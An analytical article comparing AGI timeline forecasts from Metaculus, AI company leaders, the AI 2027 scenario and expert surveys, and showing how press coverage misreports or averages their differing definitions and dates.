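In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system, but a current model should easily pass both the Winograd and SAT tests. The detailed requirements for the Turing test and the Atari game are more of an obstacle.

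In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They took GPT-4o, a baseline system, for the human 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

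It isn't clear that this would satisfy Metaculus. The site's administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, who would know which kinds of question expose a chatbot. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

The SAT condition has become hard to check. The mathematics is no longer a challenge, since by Mollick's count even GPT-4 reached the required score. But developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and they rarely disclose exactly what they used. A model could get a perfect score but exceed the ten-exam limit on training data, and people outside the company might have no way to tell.

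Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest obstacle. A player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), so an AI that beats the level hasn't necessarily met the condition. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested programs designed specifically for exploration. One of them, Go-Explore, can't hold a conversation or take an exam, but it reached all 24 rooms in 62% of runs. Its successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, nearly twice the 100-hour limit, which is 21.6 million frames at the console's 60 frames a second.

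The weak date therefore depends mostly on an old video game and on how strictly the administrators read the Turing test and SAT conditions. A quarter of the forecast probability was on dates up to September 23, 2026, which has now passed. Those dates could still be right, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, and the judges may not recognize it until later. If members became sure that no system had qualified by September 23, their median would move to 2028.

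### A model Ferrari and a two-hour conversation

The general question requires another four abilities in one system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives its older wording in full:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges must ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine.
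- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one attempt at each.

By February 2026 the third condition had become easier to meet. The wording Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded that month required only the 90% average, so one weak subject could no longer by itself keep the question from resolving.

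The two written tests no longer decide the date. Leading models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024. They should also be able to solve the APPS problems easily, but developers seldom report APPS scores any more, so someone may have to run the test specially.

The remaining conditions are the conversation and the car. The two-hour conversation test is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's, and its judges can use pictures and sound as well as text. For the car, a robot must handle small parts in the right order without help. One successful demonstration is enough for either condition, so the robot doesn't have to be reliable or cheap, but the question can't resolve until both conditions are met. This is still a far lower bar than "every task" in the 2023 researchers' survey.

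Other forecasters have given dates for much the same milestone. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. In December 2024, Metaculus members gave it a 25% chance by 2027. These forecasts were made in different years, though, and the Metaculus date moved by decades in the meantime.

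### From 2057 to 2030, by way of 2033

These are the medians at different times. The first two rows come from The Decoder's 2023 news story *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which also gave the dates from about a year earlier.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
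| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

(Grace and colleagues cite a general median of 2039 for 2023, presumably from earlier in that year.)

The forecast date for general AI moved about three years later during 2025, then most of the way back in 2026. Seven months of that return came in the 17 days to mid-March, according to medians stored by Longterm Wiki. A quoted forecast should therefore include the day it was recorded.

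"The early 2030s" was a fair summary of Metaculus' forecast last winter but is now out of date. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from 2026, gives the forecast as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which it dates to February. The newer forecast reaches 25% in March 2028 and 50% in November 2030. The forecast was also about 2030 in early 2025, but it had shifted by three years by October before returning to roughly the same date.

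Metaculus members have recently become much more confident that general AI will arrive before the 2040s, but only a little more confident that it will come very soon. In October 2025 their forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. The first date has since moved earlier by less than seven months, and the second by almost nine years.

By contrast, the weak question's median has slipped by 20 months since 2023, from January 2026 to September 2027. Members now expect to wait about one year, down from nearly three in 2023, but the wait has shrunk more slowly than they forecast. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements", and those reasons proved sound.

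### The weak date under a strong name

The Decoder ran a headline promising "human-like AI by 2026", based on a forecast of January 2026 for the weak question. It specified "weak human-like AI" in the story's first sentence, then explained the harder question and gave its date, October 2031, nearly six years later. Someone who read only the headline would not have known about the later date or that January 2026 was only a median.

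The body of the story makes a subtler error in saying that weak AGI should be able to do all the tasks a typical college graduate can easily do. The question lists only four tasks, described as easy for such a graduate. A system can pass those four and fail at many other tasks that graduates find easy, such as planning a week's meals for a family with allergies. The story also has the general system assembling "a car", which would be much harder than assembling the scale model the question asks for.

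Other writers have since mixed up the two questions too. A Longterm Wiki page last updated in January 2026 summarizes forecasts of AGI "with Metaculus predicting median of November 2027". That was close to the weak question's date at the time. Most readers would have the general question's milestone in mind, and its median was about 2033, more than five years later.

Means and medians are also easy to confuse. Manifold's copy of the general question has shown an "expected" date of 2036, which is a mean rather than a median. 80,000 Hours calls the Metaculus dates a "mean estimate" in its chart caption, although they are medians.

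### Passing the tests without doing the job

A system could meet every condition of the general question and still be unable to replace most office workers. The longest timed test lasts two hours, and none of the tests involves running a project for a month, revising the plan when it proves wrong and dealing with an unhappy client. 80,000 Hours criticizes the definition for leaving out long tasks and new scientific ideas.

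The weak question is even more exposed to it. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a forum comment, describes how a developer might further train an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting single network could also explain its answers, so it would count as unified, but nothing in its training would make it good at anything else. The Turing test offers some protection because judges can raise any subject.

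The robot requirement creates the opposite problem. Suppose an insurance company's AI handles every claim from the first phone call to the final payment in 2029, but robots still drop the Ferrari's screws until 2035. Metaculus would then record general AI six years after the office was automated. The Turing tests could cause a similar delay, because developers usually train chatbots to admit that they are machines and to refuse certain requests, and a judge can use either behavior to identify one. Someone would have to build or prompt a system specifically to pass, as Jones and Bergen did with their persona.

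Members' other forecasts suggest that they may expect this kind of delay. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median is 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But a superintelligent system should find exams and programming problems trivial, so this order makes sense only if the robot or the formal testing comes later. Alternatively, many members may be forecasting their own idea of AGI and paying little attention to the listed tests.

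### Someone has to run the tests

Neither Metaculus question normally resolves until someone shows that a system qualifies or its developer confidently and credibly says that it does. A company with a capable model has little to gain from having it explore an Atari game or build a toy car. If people dispute a claim about the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. For the general question, a similar committee can declare the conditions met even without a demonstration, so resolution depends less on a company's cooperation and more on three people's judgment.

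The weak AGI question depends on the same "silver" Turing test standard as two other Metaculus questions that have been hard to resolve. The Loebner contest has stopped running, and *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) ended with the result "Ambiguous". *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with members giving it a 60% chance, and then had to wait for a ruling.

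Such narrow, fixed conditions do make changes of opinion easier to interpret. Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract, which everyone can consult before and after the event. A company leader who predicts AGI in 2027 can lower the bar as the year approaches. The Metaculus question still has the same criteria as in 2020, including the Ferrari test, so the fall in the median from 2057 to 2030 can't officially be due to a looser definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours dislikes the definition but still treats the falling dates as part of a wider pattern among forecasters.

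The dropped MMLU condition is an exception to this, but it probably mattered little because the robot and the long conversation were already the harder parts. The change in who is forecasting is a bigger complication. The weak question had 747 forecasters in 2023 and now has about 1,800. Some of the change in the median since then must come from new forecasters, but the published median doesn't show how much. Metaculus keeps a timestamped record of every forecast, so it could find out by following only the members who forecast in both periods.

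## 2027: what company leaders said, and the AI 2027 scenario

Company leaders rarely attach a test or a probability to their AGI forecasts. A typical forecast is one sentence in an essay, an interview or a letter to a government, so its meaning depends heavily on the verb. Someone who says AGI "could" arrive by 2027 may think it only 10% likely. "We expect it in 2027" suggests a probability of at least 50%, and a company can make 2027 its goal without believing it will succeed.

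The 2027 date for AGI comes mainly from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a small group of forecasters. Neither Amodei's essays nor *AI 2027* gives 2027 as a median date, though Anthropic once came close to doing so.

### What Amodei wrote

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI". He defined the term in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in January 2026. Powerful AI has these abilities:

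- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing.
- It can do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer, and do it better than the most capable people.
- It can work alone for days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
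- Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

For desk work, this is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which only requires beating a professional at the 90th percentile.

Amodei's 2024 essay gave an earliest possible date. Lockwood, who collects AGI predictions on a personal website, quotes the main sentence: "I think it could come as early as 2026". Amodei added that it could take "much longer", and The Decoder included both points in the headline of *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*.

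Anthropic made a stronger claim in March 2025, when it announced on its website a submission to the White House science office. The announcement said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", while the submission itself said only that they "could emerge as soon as" then. The announcement credited the claim to Amodei's essay, but he had also written only "could". It also set a slightly lower standard for powerful AI. The systems it describes need only match Nobel Prize winners, and its list of abilities leaves out the millions of fast copies.

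An outsider can't tell from this what probability the company had in mind. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" might mean something like 25%. The post uses 50% as a working assumption. That number is sometimes the best available reading of Anthropic's position, but it didn't come from the company.

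In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". He later gave "a decent chance" that it comes in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it comes "in the next few". If a decent chance is less than 50% and a very strong chance is well above it, his median was between 2028 and about 2030. He mentions 2027 in a thought experiment, where he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appeared in about 2027 and to imagine advising a government on what to do.

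He reasoned that AI's measured abilities have grown smoothly for a decade as developers added computing power. If that continues, which he said was not certain, AI should be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also thought progress might speed up, because AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its own successor without help.

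By June 2026 Amodei had gone from saying that AGI "could" arrive to saying that it was "likely" to, provided that the scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer". That would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The earliest date had also slipped. In January 2026, Amodei introduced his "1–2 years" with the words "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", as if the forecast were unchanged. But two years from that earlier essay is October 2026, and two years from the new one is January 2028. The date moved later because the wait stayed the same, as it did for Omar, the invented forecaster who learns nothing. Amodei evidently did learn something, because his language about the odds became stronger over the same period.

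If companies and governments adopt Amodei's own proposals, powerful AI may arrive later than he expected, even if he judged the technology correctly. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and called for companies to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to stop AI from fully taking over the building of new AI.

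### How "could" became "will"

On January 27, Fortune (2026) published two articles about the January essay. The first reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", which is close to what Amodei wrote. In the second, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) wrote that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Kahn thought this might be Amodei's most explicit prediction yet.

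Kahn had presented an early possible date as a deadline. A hospital manager who read the first article might prepare for several possibilities, including powerful AI by 2028. After the second article, she would think Amodei had ruled out any later date, although he had written that powerful AI could be "considerably further out".

Amodei also predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some readers wondered how AI could surpass everyone in two years but affect only half of junior jobs in five. Kahn reported Amodei's explanation that companies take time to adopt what AI can already do, a distinction between capability and adoption that other reporters often leave out.

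Semafor made a similar slip in March 2025, when it reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". Anthropic had written only that the systems would "emerge", and a company can test a model internally for months before selling it.

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Lockwood notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer in late 2024 that "We basically know what to go do" to achieve AGI. This sounds like a forecast but includes no date, and a person can know how to build something without knowing when it will be done.

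In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI's goal was to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. Managers often set targets that they expect to miss, so March 2028 could be earlier than OpenAI's own median forecast. The milestone is also narrower than AGI, because an automated AI researcher has to design and run experiments on AI but needn't be able to audit a company or defend a client in court.

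Altman's goal is easier to compare with Amodei's remark about AI building its own successor than with Amodei's date for powerful AI. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be one or two years away from building its successor, so the end of his range was within two months of OpenAI's target. Their timelines are therefore closer than the headlines suggest, although Amodei was describing a possibility rather than a plan like Altman's.

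Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given later dates. Lockwood records his prediction that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, which describes the start of a process rather than a finished system. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. Because this is a median, a reporter can compare it with the Metaculus median, as long as the story explains that the two definitions differ.

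Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, uses the most definite language. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He hasn't specified a test for "smarter", so people may have no way to settle whether it has happened.

| Who and when | The event | Date | Kind of statement |
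|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 | Earliest possibility |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | Earliest possibility |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expectation |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 to early 2028 | "Decent chance" |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Likely, if scaling laws hold |
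| Altman, late 2024 | AGI | None | Slogan |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | End of the decade | 50% chance |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 | Possibility |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 | Latest date |

Anthropic's website is the only one of these sources that comes close to giving 2027 as a central estimate. A journalist could report 2027 as "the date AI leaders predict" only by combining earliest dates, a latest date and a conditional forecast, and leaving out Hassabis.

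### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company whose AI takes over all of its coding early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of the year. The year in the title therefore covers events well beyond most definitions of AGI.

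AI 2027 needed a specific date for its story and used the year its authors thought most likely (the mode), but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out. Epoch AI puts the median of Eli Lifland, another author, at about 2031 at the time of a 2025 exchange. Lifland therefore helped write a story set in 2027 while thinking the real events would probably come several years later.

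Even in *AI 2027*, powerful AI arrives later than Anthropic announced. A Redwood Research author started from the scenario's timeline to work out what would have to happen for powerful AI to exist by March 2027. The scenario reaches powerful AI somewhat after that date, and by late 2025 real progress was behind the scenario, so the author had to compress the remaining events into 60% of the time they take in it.

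The scenario made many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that continuing at this pace would move the story's takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The takeoff would begin about 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, and end about 51 months after it instead of 33.

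In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75% of the scenario's. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But they don't think the pace will hold, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for that slowdown moved their original window back by roughly another year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

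The results were also more uneven than an average pace suggests. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind the forecast, mainly because the AI 2027 team had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

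In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Their group moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026, so both men may now give earlier dates.

### What early dates are worth to a company

The usual objection to company leaders' forecasts is that the leaders benefit from early dates. Investors will pay more for a company whose AI may soon be able to do most office work. Engineers may want to work where AGI is about to be built, and governments are more likely to act on a request if the deadline is close. For example, Anthropic's March 2025 submission asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests are more urgent if powerful AI is due that year.

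Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made a version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Kahn called the January essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, because many of its remedies resemble what Anthropic already sells. Neither writer accuses Amodei of insincerity. People can sincerely believe something that is good for their business, and the benefit may make the belief harder to give up.

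Incentives don't explain the pattern of dates very well, though. Google also has shares to sell and engineers to hire, yet Hassabis gives later dates than Amodei. Lockwood's list includes the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who put AGI more than ten years away while running an AI business. If leaders chose their dates mainly to attract money, we would expect the dates to be closer together.

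Profit alone also doesn't easily explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, although a company in the lead has less to lose from one than a company trying to catch up. He complains that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation in its own favor. These charges are somewhat at odds, since frightening people about a product isn't an obvious way to sell it, though investors may take the same warning as a sign of how valuable the product will be.

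### What leaders can see

The best reply to the objection is that leaders see models months before the public does and know which training methods have started to work. Amodei cited this inside knowledge in January 2026, when he wrote that he could "feel the pace of progress" from within Anthropic and from how "the next few months of models" were shaping up.

That advantage is real, but it covers only a short period. Suppose a leader sees each model six months before everyone else. If AGI is one year away, she has already seen half of the progress that outsiders have to guess about. If it is ten years away, she has seen one-twentieth of it and has to forecast the rest from the same trends that outsiders can look up.

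The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes people from AI companies, who should have some of their bosses' inside knowledge but less reason to impress investors. In the first three waves, their forecasts were much like those of the rest of the panel. If unreleased models were clear evidence that AGI would arrive in 2027, we would expect the forecasts of people working on them to differ more. However, some of them may not have seen the newest models, and those waves took place in 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei described.

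### Missed dates

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. The year 2025 ended without AI that was smarter than any human in the sense most people would understand, and three weeks later he said it might arrive by the end of 2026. In both 2024 and 2026, his date was between one and two years away.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this forecast as a miss. By mid-August the website had settled five of the 12 predictions it tracks and judged only one correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other misses were Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and an older one that radiologists would become obsolete.

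Five results are too few to support a percentage, and the site says it picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also grades different kinds of statement in the same way. For example, Altman wrote in January 2025 that we "may" see the first agents join the workforce that year. If he thought this was 40% likely, one failure is weak evidence about his judgment.

Amodei's prediction about code was firmer but is still hard to grade, because the result depends on whose code he meant. In early 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by between June and September, according to Redwood Research. (Kahn gives the period as six to nine months, which would have given Amodei until about the end of the year.) Kahn judged the prediction largely true of Anthropic, which had built one of its products almost entirely with Claude. At most other businesses, AI wrote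 about 20% to 40% of the code.

Even a clear success would have been weaker evidence about AGI than it seemed. A Redwood Research author cites 2025 estimates from Anthropic employees that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of the code they kept. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

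### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts gives the most useful comparison between groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

These are some of the forecasts that Todd checked:

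| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
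| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's rule explains why leaders look so much worse on a pass-or-fail scorecard. If a leader predicts an event in six months and it takes nine, AI Forecast Ledger records a miss, while Todd counts the forecast as nearly right. A superforecaster who predicted five years would be further off but would escape criticism under either method until much later.

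These results are a good reason not to dismiss leaders' dates as hype, but a much weaker reason to believe in 2027. Under the rule, the actual wait is one to three times as long as leaders predict. Applying it to Amodei's "1–2 years" of January 2026 puts the arrival of powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2032, a range that includes the current Metaculus median and Hassabis's date as well as Amodei's own. Nobody knows whether the rule works for longer waits, because Todd had only 18 months to look at.

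The results also aren't as independent as they look. Someone who correctly expects a hot summer will do well at predicting sales of ice cream, sunscreen and electric fans, but she has only been right about the weather. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. It did, so people who had expected it to last made good forecasts on nearly every benchmark. Company leaders may have had good evidence for expecting this, or they may have been optimists who would have given the same forecasts in a slower year.

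The more cautious forecasters did well on one subject, AI's effect on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The leaders' worst misses were also about the wider economy, such as predicting that agents would join the workforce. Kahn found Amodei "largely accurate" about when some abilities would arrive but less reliable about their impact. Amodei's date for powerful AI is a forecast of ability, so his record on abilities counts in his favor. But Todd scored forecasts of revenue and test results, and the AI Digest survey found that people who agree about next year's test results can still disagree by decades about AGI.

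### A date that someone can check

An author at Redwood Research proposed a test for Anthropic's forecast. It would count as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: run AI research without people, do nearly all remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The post put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Its main argument was that Anthropic's date required much faster progress than the existing trend. To be on schedule, AI would have to speed up research engineers about fivefold by September 2026 and do essentially all of their work by December. But the trend suggested only that AI would be completing three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026.

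AI reached that level about eight months early, so progress was faster than the trend implied, and 6% now looks too low. The more demanding part of the schedule is harder for outsiders to check. Amodei wrote in September that AI's role in building new AI was "starting to happen" across the industry. That is still some way short of a laboratory that no longer needs its engineers. If Anthropic's 2025 expectation is right, that should change within a few months.

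## Coverage that compares or averages the dates

Each well-known date makes sense when read with the question that produced it. Some publications omit the questions and treat the dates as comparable, either by averaging them or by printing them side by side.

### AIMultiple's 10,000 predictions

*AGI/Singularity*, by Dilmegani at the technology research company AIMultiple, draws on 10,000 predictions in its November 9, 2026 version and concludes that AGI will arrive "between late 2020s and early 2030s". But the same page reports that in most surveys, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls between 2047 and 2061.

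Dilmegani's main chart has three categories: surveys of scientists, individual experts, and prediction markets. When a category contains several forecasts from the same year, Dilmegani plots their weighted average. The chart never averages a survey with a chief executive, which is to its credit. But the description of the method doesn't explain what the weights are, and each category still mixes different events. These are four of the forecasts listed for August 2026:

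| Milestone | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | 1,800 | 2028 |
| Long, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus) | 180 | 2029 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | 1,900 | 2033 |
| High-quality, adversarial Turing test (Manifold) | 1,100 | 2034 |

(Metaculus itself showed November 2030 for general AI at some point in the second half of the year, so the 2033 may be out of date.)

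Weighted by number of participants, these four forecasts average 2031, which isn't the forecast for any of the four milestones. An average like this can also move in the wrong direction. If an AI passed the weak question's tests next year, that question would close, leaving three that average 2033, and the chart would show AGI moving two years further away because AI had reached a milestone.

Some of the market forecasts give a probability rather than a predicted date. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave a 45% chance that OpenAI will achieve AGI by 2030. Dilmegani doesn't explain how to turn this probability about one company into a year.

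The total of 10,000 is also too high. It includes 3,900 market predictions, which is almost exactly the combined number of participants in the three Metaculus questions, so a member who answered all three was probably counted three times. Dilmegani also counts 2,778 people from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although only 1,714 of them answered the question that produced the 2047 date.

In May 2026 a reader asked why the chart shows scientists expecting AGI in 2045 when surveyed in 2012, but in 2068 when surveyed in 2018. Sıla Ermut, an analyst at AIMultiple, replied that researchers had probably come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence is. A likelier explanation is that the two surveys asked about different events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave 2068 as the date for automating 99% of paid tasks, and 2043 for automating 90%. If Dilmegani had used the 90% date,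 the chart would show the expected date moving from 2045 to 2043.

The individual predictions are just as mixed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2024 that AI would match people on any test within five years. The list also includes a 2040 date for Patrick Winston, an MIT professor who had said he would name 20 years only "with a knife at my throat". When a reader suggested in 2021 that Winston was joking, Dilmegani agreed and rewrote the entry, but kept the date.

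### From "as early as 2026" to "within the next 3 months"

Reporters who relied on this analysis made its problems worse. In early 2025, Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* said that the 2023 survey suggested AGI by 2040 "at the latest", and that Amodei thought it might come as soon as 2026. The survey's averaged forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so it is more likely to come after 2040 than before. Live Science defined AGI as AI with "superhuman intelligence that can perform well at various tasks". This differs from both the survey's "every task" and Amodei's list of abilities, and the article doesn't mention that the two dates are for different events.

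Popular Mechanics also covered the analysis. When the blogger intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted the article in September 2025, its headline was *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. By January 2026 the headline had become *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (Popular Mechanics, 2026). According to the article, the six-month figure came from one executive, Amodei, who thought AGI was about that far away, while most respondents expected it within half a century. The article mentions that AGI and superintelligence are different thresholds, but the headline refers only to the "singularity". Amodei's own estimate in January 2026 was "as little as 1–2 years", and April passed without a singularity.

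The Atlantic handled definitions better. In February, *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026) compared company leaders' dates. Amodei had said powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2026, Hassabis that AGI might take another decade, and Altman that it "kind of went whooshing by." Wong concluded that the differences show how "squishy" the leaders' notions of AGI are. That warning is useful, but Amodei's and Hassabis's dates also come from different parts of their ranges. Amodei's was the earliest he thought possible, while a decade was near the late end of Hassabis's range. Their medians were probably within about two years of each other.

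Gizmodo compared executives' dates for superintelligence with the LEAP panel's forecasts and described the panel's rapid scenario as the tech leaders' timeline. But the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that scenario, and it isn't any executive's forecast.

### 2035, 2038 or 2052

A reader who sees 2047, 2030 and 2027 in one article may be tempted to split the difference:

(2047 + 2030 + 2027) / 3 ≈ 2035

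This gives one executive as much influence as 1,714 researchers. Weighting each date by the number of people behind it seems fairer:

(1,714 × 2047 + 1,900 × 2030 + 1 × 2027) / 3,615 ≈ 2038

When the dates are weighted by the number of people who gave them, the executive's date hardly affects the average. Changing it from 2027 to 2100 would move the result by about a week. But this weighting should also include the 774 researchers who gave the 2116 date, because they took the same survey in the same month and their question seems to describe almost the same event. Including them moves the average to 2052.

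Averages of these dates, such as 2035, don't forecast any event, because the dates refer to different events. The 2047 date requires machines that can do every task, including plumbing, more cheaply than people. The 2030 date requires a system that can pass a long Turing test and build a model Ferrari. The 2027 date requires millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners. Someone checking the average in 2035 wouldn't know what to look for, and weighting the dates differently wouldn't help.

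The dates are also different statistics. Two are medians and the third is an early possibility, so averaging them is like averaging two people's usual commute times with a third person's fastest.

Even when everyone is forecasting the same event, the average of their medians can mislead. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely by 2030 and 90% likely by 2035. Another thinks it is 10% likely by 2035 and 50% likely by 2050. The average of their medians is 2040, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035.

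### Comparisons that keep the definitions

A writer can compare forecasts without averaging them. 80,000 Hours keeps five groups apart in its review and gives each group's weaknesses. It compares the years by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by | One weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to hype their work |
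| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus members | January 2025 | 2027 | Probably unusually interested in AI |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Limited knowledge of AI |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Selected for thinking AI is important |

The author gives some weight to every group but doesn't calculate an average year, and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility and that many expect it to take much longer. Unlike a single year, a conclusion that broad can hold under different definitions of AGI.

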